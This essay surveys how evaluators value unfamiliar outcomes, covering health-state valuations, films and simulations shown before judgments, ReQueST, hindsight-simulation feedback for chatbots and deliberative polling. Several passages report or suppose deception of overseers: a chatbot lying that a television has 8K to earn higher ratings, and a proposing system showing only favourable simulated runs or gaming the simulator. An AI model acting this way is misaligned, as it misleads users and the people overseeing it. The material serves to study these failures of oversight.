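Health economists have used reports of this kind for decades. In a time trade-off, a person considers living ten years in some state of health, then says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7. Multiplying this value by the number of years spent in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, which governments use to compare treatments.

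The answer can depend on who is asked. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that members of the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. Using the patients' figure makes treatments that extend life on dialysis look better and treatments that restore dialysis patients to full health look worse. Ten more years of life on dialysis are worth 5.6 quality-adjusted years by the patients' valuation and 3.9 by the public's. Giving someone ten years of full health instead of ten years on dialysis is worth 4.4 by the patients' valuation and 6.1 by the public's.

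The gap isn't always this large. A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference between patients and the public, while a 2010 meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients gave somewhat higher values in time trade-offs.

One explanation is that healthy people imagine illness badly. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, had dialysis patients and healthy people repeatedly record their moods during daily life. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be. Recording moods as they occur avoids memory errors, but patients might still mean something different by "happy" if they compare themselves with other patients or with their own worst days.

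A related explanation, suggested by *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, is that people judge a described event against a neutral baseline, while those who live through it gradually shift their baseline, so the event seems less intense to them.

*Misimagining the Unimaginable* concludes that patients misreport their well-being to some extent, but that healthy people also mispredict it. If so, the gap between patients' reports and healthy people's predictions reflects both errors, and replacing the predictions with the reports would probably overcorrect.

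Researchers have also tried to improve healthy people's predictions. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) compared exercises designed to counter focalism with exercises that drew attention to how feelings change as people adapt. According to Walsh and Ayton's summary, the focalism exercises had limited effect, but the adaptation exercises reduced the bias in predictions about health.

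This exercise seems easy to give evaluators, but it could make them too optimistic about conditions that people don't get used to. The Happier Lives Institute singles out mental illness and chronic pain as conditions that people adapt to less. Stories from people who have had an experience pose a similar difficulty. Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2015) found in *Experience Narratives Targeting the Direction of Bias Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors* that stories about medical experiences made people's predictions more accurate when chosen to counter a known bias. Nobody knows which way evaluators err about the town. An exercise for them should therefore have them consider how both the pleasure of company and embarrassment might fade, and whether some feelings would grow stronger with time.

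### Whose values should count

The main argument for using patients' values is that patients know what they are valuing. A healthy person who rates dialysis at 0.39 may be rating the fear of a diagnosis rather than ordinary life on dialysis three years later. Ignoring patients' own assessments of their lives can also be insulting, particularly if it leads a government to treat prolonging those lives as less worthwhile.

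Those who favor using the public's valuations point out that the public pays for health care and that anyone might need it. They also worry that adaptation distorts patients' judgment. A person who can no longer walk in the mountains may stop wanting to, and then report that they have lost nothing important. If governments took such reports at face value, they would have little reason to prevent the disability, and the better people coped with a loss, the less help they would get. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should fund, uses the public's valuations.

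In 2002, Paul Menzel and colleagues distinguished between ways that patients adapt to their condition. Some learn new skills or find new activities they enjoy, and their higher ratings reflect a real improvement. Others forget what good health was like or lower their expectations, so their higher ratings are a weaker reason to think that their condition is less bad.

An interviewer could look for the same difference in the town. One resident might say that they used to worry about what the neighbours thought, but stopped once they remembered how little the neighbours thought about them. This resident has learned something an evaluator can check and weigh. Another might be unable to name anything they would want to keep to themselves. They may have lost interest in privacy for good reasons, but their contentment is poor evidence that privacy wasn't worth having.

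It seems best to let residents settle what daily life feels like and to give people who have not yet adapted a say in how much the losses matter. People considering the implant could also describe what they fear losing, and residents could say whether they lost it and whether they miss it.

Former residents know both lives and no longer have the implant, but their reports may still be inaccurate. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste into a bag, valued that state lower than people who still had one did. Former patients may see the loss more clearly, or they may remember the experience as worse than it was. Gilbert favours the second kind of explanation in general. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he says that surrogates' experience must be recent because "People are very poor at remembering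 how happy they were".

### When nobody has lived through the outcome

All of this assumes that somebody has had the experience. When an AI system first proposes the implant programme, there are no residents to ask, and the claim that nine in ten would not go back is only a forecast. The evaluator can then use reports only from people whose situation is similar in some way.

Members of a closed religious community know what it is like when neighbours learn almost everything about them. People with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall most days of their adult lives in detail, know what it is like to have far more memories than usual. People who have moved from living alone to a shared house know how company affects loneliness. Each group can report on one aspect of life in the town, but the religious community's shared beliefs may make exposure bearable. None of these people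 remember a day as somebody else felt it.

Adding the reports together doesn't solve this. Suppose they support the earlier values of −3 for exposure and +2 for company, which total −1. In the town, the same memories cause both effects, and everyone is equally exposed. Embarrassment might matter much less when the neighbour who knows about it has done things just as embarrassing, and the total could then be positive. Or company might be worth less when nobody chose to offer it. Analogies inform an evaluator about the familiar parts of the outcome, but not about how those parts combine, which is what makes the outcome new.

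A small trial would produce the combination itself. Its organisers would need to recruit adjacent homes, since twenty volunteers scattered across the region would have no neighbours with implants to remember. Even then, secrets would spread no further than the last house in the row, volunteers could visit friends who knew nothing about their week, and burglars could still rob the rest of the town. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about effects that depend on everyone taking part. It could also miss uncommon harms. If the implant seriously distresses 5% of people, or 200 residents of the town, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty randomly chosen volunteers would include none of them.

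If the region let anybody have the implant, early adopters could give thousands of reports over several years. But people who expect to like something are more likely to try it, and those who dislike it tend to stop. In the earlier example, 70% of people gain 4 from the programme and 30% lose 8, for an average of 0.4. If those who would gain are three times as likely to sign up, they make up 87.5% of adopters, whose average benefit is 2.5. If half of the unhappy adopters then have the implant removed, the average benefit among the remaining users is 3.2, and 93% of them are people who gained. A survey of current users could then find that more than nine in ten would not go back, even though the programme would harm three in ten people if everybody had to join.

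The region can correct part of this error by following everyone who signs up, including those who drop out, and by offering places at random to people willing to try the implant. Neither measure includes people who would refuse it. Their reactions matter most if the programme is to cover all 4,000 residents, but it would be unethical to give them the implant against their will to obtain their reports. The evaluator can ask them why they refuse, and check whether early adopters who once had the same worries found those worries justified.

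## Showing or simulating the outcome before asking for a judgment

An evaluator who cannot question a resident may be able to watch one. A developer could film a family in a small trial of the implant, which would show a real instance of the outcome. If nobody has the implant yet, a designer could render an imagined morning in the town with shared memories, as architects render buildings before construction. Or a model could simulate what would happen if the region went ahead, such as which families would leave and who would stop confiding in friends.

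A film can mislead viewers by showing an unusual family. A rendering can also depict the mornings inaccurately, and a simulation can be wrong about what would happen. Vivid material can change a judgment without informing it, so what viewers learn from each medium also matters.

### A film of a patient with advanced dementia

Doctors sometimes ask older people which treatments they would want if they developed advanced dementia, because patients who have it can no longer answer. Most people have to imagine the condition from a few sentences. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a film would help.

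Their randomised trial involved 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read everyone the same description of advanced dementia as an incurable condition that leaves people unable to communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Then 94 of them watched a two-minute film of a patient who does not respond when people talk to her, is pushed in a wheelchair and is fed pureed food.

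Participants then chose between life-prolonging care, limited care (which includes hospital treatment but not resuscitation) and comfort care, which aims only to relieve symptoms. Of those who had only heard the description, 64% chose comfort care, compared with 86% of those who had also seen the film. When a researcher phoned six weeks later, 29% of those who had not seen the film had changed their choice, versus 6% of those who had.

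Some of that difference in stability would arise by chance, because most people who saw the film gave the same answer, so even two answers picked at random from that group would usually match. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 with the film and 0.35 without, so the film seems to have made people's choices steadier.

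The film also seems to have improved people's understanding. On five true-or-false questions, such as whether patients can walk, those who saw it averaged 4.5 correct answers and the others 3.8. The interviewer had already read out most of the answers, so the pictures may have helped people take in facts they had just heard. But the soundtrack repeated the description, so viewers heard it twice. A third group that heard the description twice without the pictures would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

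Volandes and colleagues infer that the steadier choices reflected people's values more accurately. However, a film that misled everyone in the same way would also produce steady choices. They acknowledge that a film can favour a particular point of view, and theirs showed only one patient. The investigator who shot and edited it also made the follow-up calls, knowing who had watched it.

El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) found a similar shift in a later trial of 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. According to *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a review of such trials, 68% of those who saw a six-minute film and received a checklist would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who only heard a description. Knowledge scores were again higher with the film.

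The results are less clear when people decide for somebody else, as evaluators usually do. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* summarises a trial with 302 pairs of nursing-home residents and relatives. Some of the relatives watched an 18-minute film and had a structured meeting with staff. Three months later, these relatives rated communication slightly higher than the others did (6.0 against 5.6), but agreement about the goals of care was no better. By nine months or the resident's death, whichever came first, 88% of them felt that they and the staff agreed, compared with 71% of the others.

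A film of dementia shows how a patient looks to a visitor, which may be much of what people want to know when they think about their families. It cannot show what the illness is like for the patient. A film of the town would be even less informative, because a resident waking up with a neighbour's memories looks like anybody else waking up.

### A flight over a coastline

Economists have tried simulating landscapes that don't exist yet. In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009) studied a stretch of the Norfolk coast in England with a nature reserve, tidal mudflats and farmland. Each of 288 university students made 16 choices between keeping the present mix of land and changing it in return for a higher annual water bill. One group saw the area of each type of land in hectares, a second saw computer-generated flights over the landscape each option would produce,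 and a third saw both.

The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people valued a hectare of nature reserve. All three groups valued avoiding a loss more than an equal gain, but the gap was about half as large for those who saw the landscape.

| What people saw | Value of gaining a hectare | Value of losing a hectare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | £0.22 | £0.93 | £0.71 |
| Flight | £0.15 | £0.49 | £0.35 |
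| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | £0.39 |

Choices were also less erratic with the flights. The random part of people's choices had a variance of 1.94 with figures, 1.46 with flights and 1.20 with both.

Bateman and colleagues describe the information as objectively identical in all three versions. But viewers of the flight could see how much of that coast fifty hectares covers, which few people can work out from the number. They valued the loss less, apparently because it looked smaller than it sounded. If the flight had worked mainly by stirring emotion, the sight of a vanishing nature reserve should have made them value the loss more. The result fits the earlier evidence that people judge a quantity badly without a reference point.

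A smaller gap makes the valuations more consistent, but £0.49 could still be wrong. Bateman and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing health insurance in which some plans were clearly worse than others. People who had only satisfaction ratings chose an inferior plan 45% of the time, and adding visual information reduced this to 16%.

Pictures can still leave out something important. The students disliked flooded land on average, although the researchers point out that the mudflats are a valuable habitat. Someone flying over a mudflat can't see the creatures living in it.

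The researchers generated their landscapes from maps, land heights and flooding scenarios to avoid inventing them. A designer could render the town's streets just as accurately, but the streets aren't what is new about the town. The designer could also film a neighbour's day from the neighbour's point of view and play it in a headset. The viewer would see that day without remembering it or feeling what the neighbour felt, and the designer would have to choose which neighbour and which day to film.

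### Rating behaviour before an agent acts

Simulation also helps AI developers because people can judge dangerous behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early method called ReQueST, in which people evaluate hypothetical behaviour. It addressed the problem that a reward model trained only on an agent's actual behaviour may not recognise a hazard the agent rarely met during training.

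1. The agent explores at random, and a model learns to predict what its actions lead to.
2. The method uses this model to compose behaviour that never happened. A person labels each step of that behaviour good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
3. The developer deploys an agent that plans its actions to get the highest predicted reward.

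In the second step, the method looks for four kinds of behaviour. The first is behaviour on which the networks' predictions differ, because labelling it will improve them most. The second is behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that the person can catch predictions that are too high. The third is behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger. The fourth is behaviour unlike any the person has already labelled.

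Each search maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where τ is a sequence of states and actions, J measures how useful a label for τ would be, and p is the probability of τ under the learned model. Lowering λ allows less realistic examples, which may be more informative but which the person may not understand.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It trained from a corner near the goal and was then tested from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without the agent entering one, and the deployed agent never entered one either. The comparison methods, which learned only from real behaviour in the training corner, produced agents that fell into the trap 75% of the time. The researchers had designed the task to favour imagined examples. When the agents started from the training corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the comparison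 methods and sometimes did worse.

Realism mattered more in a car-racing game, where the method worked best with realistic examples. The exploration in the first step can also be dangerous, but Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of safe experts instead.

These experiments used programs that knew the correct labels in place of human evaluators, so the results show how useful labels are when they are right. Reddy and colleagues say that people may be unable to judge an agent that manages a public transit system or a long course of drug treatment. The same problem applies to the town. A developer could search for the programme with the highest predicted rating and show it to evaluators before anybody builds it, as a test of the reward model. But if the evaluators miss what is wrong with the programme, their labels will confirm the model's mistake.

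### Feedback after simulated consequences

ReQueST still relies on people to foresee whatever the simulated behaviour leaves out. Liang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators simulated consequences before asking for a rating. Feedback is called foresight feedback if a person gives it before seeing the consequences, and hindsight feedback if they give it afterwards.

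They define the benefit to a user as U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed over the period after the user's conversation with an AI system ends. Here r is how good each moment is given the state of the world s, the user's action a and the user's preferences θ, and γ gives later moments less weight. EU(s, z; θ) is the expected benefit if the conversation ends with the world in state s and the user in state of mind z, which influences what the user does next. The two values are then:

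- Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z).
- Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a world model, P(s | w), where w is the information available to that model.

The formulas differ only in where s comes from. A chatbot can change the user's beliefs, so training it on foresight value rewards it for making the world sound better than it is.

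Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of those on sale has it. In the study, a purchase that fails the requirement is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. If the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot admits that no television qualifies, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. Foresight feedback therefore rewards the lie and hindsight feedback rewards the honest answer. (The 90% is invented.)

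In each round of data collection, the chatbot receives a table with the prices and eight features of three products. A simulated shopper, who cannot see the table, asks questions and then buys one product or none. The shopper then learns something about the result from the world model, such as whether the purchase meets the shopper's requirement, and chooses the better of this experience and another one. Ordinary RLHF is the same except that the shopper compares the two experiences before learning the result.

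For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them either to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, or to adjust the chatbot directly towards the preferred conversations. A larger language model simulated the shopper and served as the world model. Training on hindsight feedback raised both the simulated shoppers' satisfaction and the actual benefit to them, whereas training on immediate ratings had pushed the benefit below zero.

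The method fails if the simulated outcome depends on what the chatbot said. A world model that reads the false claim about 8K might simulate a happy shopper watching films in 8K, and the lie would earn a high rating. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The conversation can still affect which product the shopper buys, but not whether that product has 8K.

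They argue that a world model can then contain errors without giving the chatbot an incentive to distort anything. This seems right, but the chatbot could still benefit from existing errors. If the world model wrongly treats every television of one brand as having 8K resolution, training will reward the chatbot for steering shoppers to that brand. The selection effects described earlier can therefore also occur with a simulator.

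The researchers also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, spread over ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask a chatbot about the price and the feature they needed. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

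| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings also had no significant relationship with how well a purchase served the buyer.

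This is good evidence that hindsight helps when a rater lacks a simple fact, in this case whether a product had some feature. The researchers could look that up in their own table. Participants already knew what they needed, so learning the fact was enough for them to rate the purchase properly. Liang and colleagues say that longer, more complicated chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt as they run.

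A simulation of the town might show that residents stop confiding in their friends. This would inform an evaluator who hadn't thought of it, just as learning that the television lacks 8K informs a shopper. But the evaluator would still have to judge how bad it is to live without confiding in friends, which can't be looked up in a table.

### Previewing an agent's plan

People who supervise AI agents have a similar difficulty, because they often approve one action at a time without seeing where it leads. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that agents should show several simulated futures before acting. In its example, an agent planning a trip suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The preview shows a 30% risk of delay and two alternatives: a later flight that avoids the risk for another $50, and a route through a different airport that the traveller hadn't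 considered.

The designer of a preview has to decide how far ahead to look, how many futures to include and how much detail to give. Looking further ahead reveals more consequences but makes errors more likely to build up. In their proposal, which they didn't test, He and Lim warn that a language model may invent parts of a simulation, leave out important connections or make predictions that are too optimistic.

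*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested a related idea with people who use AI agents to write software. Its system takes a recording of someone working with one agent and infers what that person wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. It then replays part of the session with other agents, while a simulation of the user responds to them. Sixteen users predicted how three agents would rank on their own work, then read the replays without knowing which agent was which. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

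In the replays, real agents worked on real programming tasks, so the user was the main thing to simulate. Even so, in 52% of the test replays the simulated user asked at least once for work that the real user had never requested. Participants thought that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. The previews changed people's minds, but the study didn't follow participants to see whether their new rankings served them better.

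Previewing how a crowd will behave is harder. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) built emergency planners a simulation of 12,278 people at a university graduation ceremony. A language model generates each person's intended destination and a reason for it, and a separate program calculates how the crowd moves. Planners can change an announcement or block an exit and see what happens. Five professionals used it to compare alternatives and investigate surprising behaviour, and found weaknesses in their plans that they hadn't noticed.

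Li and colleagues present the system as an aid to reasoning, not as a way to predict what a crowd will do, and this seems the right way to use it. If a simulated family goes back into danger to find a grandparent, planners can recognise that real families might do the same, even if the simulation is badly wrong about how many would. They would have more trouble recognising realistic behaviour in a simulated town where people have one another's memories.

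Previews can also be short summaries. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people approved 24.2% of unsafe actions when the screen summarised their combined consequences and 32.5% when it listed the same facts in time order. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the summary to 3.8 points more.

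### When nobody can check the simulation

A simulation of the town would have to predict how people behave in circumstances that have never existed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that in simulated worlds the model can take shortcuts or fail to match the world it is meant to represent. The survey recommends checking whether what an agent learns in simulation transfers to the real setting, which nobody can do for the town before it exists. A developer could test the simulator on befriending services or on villages where everybody knows everybody's business, but success there would be little evidence that it could predict the effects of shared memories.

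Errors also accumulate. Suppose each simulated month has a 95% chance of being right in every important respect, given that the earlier months were right. A two-year simulation then has a 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, chance of being right throughout. An evaluator who reads only the final month will not know where the simulation went wrong.

Simulated people are a further source of error. The title of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls users simulated by language models "unreliable proxies" for human ones. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated people is really an observational study, in which the groups may differ in more than what the researcher set out to change. For example, a developer might ask a model to simulate the town with and without implants. If the model fills the first version with sociable enthusiasts and the second with lonely pensioners, the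 difference in happiness will be partly due to the residents rather than the implants.

A simulation also has to supply details that nobody knows. The original description doesn't specify whether residents can withhold a day, but a simulated resident who has just had an affair either can or cannot hide it. Evaluators may then rate the town on a detail that the model made up, and that detail will seem as certain as the rest of the story. Running the simulation a hundred times would show how much such details vary, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A developer could also mark each statement as measured, implied by the plan or invented. An evaluator who lowers a rating because of an invented affair would then know to ask how likely an affair is.

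The danger is greater if the system that proposed the programme also writes the simulation. It could show a run in which the implants bring a lonely widow new friends and leave out one in which they break up a marriage. Both runs might be realistic, but showing only the first would favour approval. A separate simulator should therefore receive the plan without the arguments for it, and its developer should train it to be accurate rather than to please evaluators. This would not fully solve the problem, because the system could still search for plans that the simulator overrates.

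Evaluators can rate several possible outcomes without being told that any of them will happen, which reduces reliance on the simulator. Suppose an evaluator gives the town a 5 if residents keep confiding in their friends and a 3 if they stop. If forecasters estimate a 40% chance that residents stop, the expected rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. Evidence from a trial could later change the 40%, and nobody would have to rate the town again. The simulator then helps find outcomes worth asking about, including unlikely ones, which can still reveal something about the evaluator's values. This method doesn't help evaluators who can't judge either version of the town even from an accurate description.

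### Rewarding results or approving steps

Hindsight feedback deals with poor foresight by rewarding results that evaluators have seen. Step-by-step approval takes nearly the opposite approach to the same problem, rewarding an action based only on what an overseer expects of it.

The television example shows the weakness of approving each step. An overseer who approves each of the chatbot's replies but can't check the specifications may approve the false claim about 8K because it sounds helpful. Revealing the result corrects this error. Without that correction, step-by-step approval depends on the overseer's forecasts already being good enough.

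Hindsight feedback can reward a system for making outcomes look good through tricks, which is why Farquhar and colleagues were wary of it. In the implant trial example, evaluators who see a simulation of delighted volunteers may reward the system for recruiting unusually sociable people. Step-by-step approval gives the system no reason to learn this trick.

Using simulations to teach overseers, rather than to score particular actions, might give some of the benefit of both. Before the system proposes any volunteers, the official overseeing the trial could study simulated trials with sociable volunteers, with lonely ones and with people picked at random. They might notice that trials with sociable volunteers make the implant look much better than it would be for the whole town, and decide to approve only random selection. The system would then gain nothing by proposing sociable volunteers.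 The official's rule would depend on the quality of the simulations, but a rule that favours random selection is fairly safe even if the simulated volunteers are unrealistic.

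## Giving evaluators time, information and discussion

An official who studies simulated trials before judging real proposals has more time and information than most raters get, and might learn more by discussing the simulations with colleagues. Deliberative methods usually combine time, information and discussion. Organisers teach people about an issue, let them discuss it and then ask what they think. If opinions change, it is hard to tell which of the three was responsible. This matters to a developer because ten extra minutes per rating costs far less than a weekend of discussion.

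### What each ingredient could repair

More time mainly helps evaluators read the description properly and work out its consequences. Someone who mistook the town's shared memories for pooled camera footage may notice the mistake on a second reading, and someone who keeps thinking may realise that friends would stop confiding in one another. But more time doesn't give evaluators any new facts. AISI asks whether longer reflection would improve the training of AI systems, since it leaves fewer ratings to train on. It also cites research suggesting that people should decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly. Presumably someone who is stuck on a very hard question after ten minutes is often still stuck after an hour.

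*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effects of reflection and discussion. The 1,173 participants gave their opinion on a seven-point scale at the start, just before a group discussion and after it. Before the discussion, opinions moved by an average of 0.24 points among people who had no reflection task, 0.30 among those who reflected unaided and 0.42 among those guided by an AI system. After the discussion, the average changes from the start were 0.79, 0.76 and 0.73 points respectively, with no reliable difference between them. Guided reflection therefore seems to have made some of the change happen earlier without increasing the total. An evaluator who works alone might get part of the effect of a discussion this way, though the experiment doesn't show that reflection or discussion improved people's opinions.

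Information can fill gaps in a description, such as whether residents can have the implant removed, and can correct an evaluator's forecast of what residents will do. It can also include the reference points and surrogate reports discussed earlier, which help evaluators imagine the outcome and choose a number.

Discussion lets evaluators share what they notice. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of realising that the neighbours of a bereaved family will wake up with memories of the family's grief. In a group of six, there is a 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, chance that at least one person realises this and can tell the others. Evaluators may also become clearer about what their ratings mean if they have to defend a 3 to someone who chose 5.

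In a 2017 South Korean poll, organisers asked a panel whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors. They surveyed the panel before giving it any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. According to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the undecided share fell from about 36% to 25% and then to 3%, while the share in favour among people who took a side barely changed (57.0%, 59.3% and 59.2%).

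### Valuing coral that few people have seen

Environmental economists have often had to ask people how much they value things they know nothing about. The world's largest concentration of cold-water coral lies off Norway, mostly too deep for divers. Most of the discoveries are recent, and Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues point out in *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods* that many Norwegians have never heard of the coral. A government deciding whether to restrict fishing nearby may still want to know how much its citizens value it.

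A willingness-to-pay survey asks people how much money they would give up for a good. Lienhoop and MacMillan explain that answering is fairly straightforward for familiar goods, because people can recall preferences they already have and weigh them against their budget. But governments most need such surveys for complex or unfamiliar public goods, and people may have no settled preference about those until somebody asks.

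One common format is the discrete choice experiment. Respondents see cards showing several options, such as protecting a small or a large area of coral at different annual costs, and the status quo at no extra cost. If the value of an option is b × (area protected) − c × (cost), a respondent should be willing to pay b/c for one more unit of area. For example, if b is 0.6 and c is 0.02 per pound, that unit is worth £30.

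*Valuing unfamiliar and complex environmental goods* (Sandorf, Aanesen and Navrud, 2016) compares the same choice experiment on coral protection run in workshops and through an internet panel. The internet respondents watched the workshops' visual presentation on video. The two methods sampled the population equally well, but the internet survey produced significantly lower valuations, partly because many internet respondents chose the status quo. This was more common among people who rushed through the questions or thought the survey would have no consequences.

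Because both groups received the same information, the difference probably came from something else about the workshops, such as more attention, the company of other people or a stronger sense that the answers mattered. The comparison can't show which, or whether the higher valuation was right, since people may feel awkward about refusing to protect coral in front of others who have come to discuss it. In a 2002 study of wild goose conservation in Scotland, Douglas MacMillan and colleagues found the opposite effect, with people who attended two meetings a week apart offering much less than people in ordinary interviews.

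Better-informed people can also neglect part of the question. *Valuing Unfamiliar and Complex Ecosystem Services* (Sandorf, 2016) describes a study in which respondents who scored above average on a quiz about cold-water coral were significantly less likely to pay attention to the cost of the options. They seemed more likely to consider the other attributes, but this difference was significant for only one. In the example above, if ignoring cost halves the average value of c, the estimated value of the coral doubles to £60 even though nobody cares about it more. An evaluator who has just heard a moving presentation about loneliness might similarly forget to ask what the implants cost.

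Many raters of AI outputs work alone and online, so the problems with the internet panel probably apply to them too. Sandorf concludes that internet panels can work for unfamiliar goods if researchers take care with the information they provide, convince respondents that their answers matter and discourage rushing. A developer could do all of this without holding workshops.

### Practice with the question

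Another remedy is to let people answer the same kind of question several times. Many surveys ask whether a respondent would pay a price, such as £20, and then ask about a higher price if they say yes or a lower one if they say no. The valuations researchers infer often depend on the first price, and the first and second answers often imply different valuations.

Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, used repeated questions of this sort to compare three accounts of preferences: Plott's view that people discover their preferences through practice, the coherent arbitrariness of Ariely and colleagues, and the simpler idea that preferences are well formed from the start. As people gained experience, their answers converged towards what standard economic theory predicts, and the usual effects of the first price disappeared. Bateman and colleagues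 concluded that people learn their preferences through repetition.

In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues add a fourth possibility, that answers are both inconsistent and arbitrary. The same evaluator could fall into different categories on different questions. They might have a firm view about burglary from the start, discover their view about shared childcare with practice, and only ever have an arbitrary view about remembering a stranger's day.

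Answering more questions about a programme doesn't give people experience of living with it, so they presumably learn mostly how to compare amounts of money with amounts of the good. Practice should therefore help evaluators turn a view of the town into a rating much more than it helps them imagine living there.

A developer could check whether practice removes arbitrary differences or just makes answers consistent. Half the evaluators would first rate several dreadful towns, and the other half several delightful ones. Suppose the first group then gives the town with shared memories a 5 and the second gives it a 3. Both groups would next rate the same varied set of towns, then rate the town with shared memories again. If their ratings still differed by two points, practice would not have removed the arbitrary effect of which towns they saw first.

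### Deliberative polling

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, combines all three ingredients. It aims to find out what a representative group of people would think about an issue if they had a good opportunity to consider it. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Organisers recruit a representative sample of participants and a control group.
2. Both groups answer a questionnaire.
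3. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and prepare questions for experts.
5. Experts answer these questions in front of all the participants.
6. Both groups answer the questionnaire again.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) presents the results of a poll on AI agents that the lab held with Meta in October 2024. Nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and a control group of 1,033 answered both questionnaires without deliberating. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants considered 19 proposals, including whether agents should remember what users have done. They preferred having users actively choose this, with reminders,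 to having it on by default.

Participants became less likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI, or that more proactive agents are intrusive. They became more likely to agree that agents save companies time and money and help people be creative. They also understood some facts about AI better, but still found technical points difficult, such as why models produce false statements.

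Two more polls followed in 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October poll, which covered Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before it becomes final. Conditional answers like these can still guide a decision when the details change, so they are useful for unfamiliar outcomes. For example, an evaluator could accept the implant programme on the condition that residents can withhold a day.

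A control group that answers two questionnaires shows how much opinion would have changed without the event, but it can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. The lab's *California Considers* polled more than 700 Californians on the future of their state and used two control groups, only one of which watched the briefing video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for the implant programme ends at 40% in the group without the video, 50% in the group with it and 53% among people who go through the full process. The video would then account for 10 of the 13 points, and a developer could probably save the cost of the discussion.

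### The Habermas Machine and its successors

An AI system can also mediate the discussion. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained one called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine these predictions, showed the group the winning statements, and revised them in response to members' criticisms.

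The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions with one another, so the mediated statements and criticism seem to have helped reduce division.

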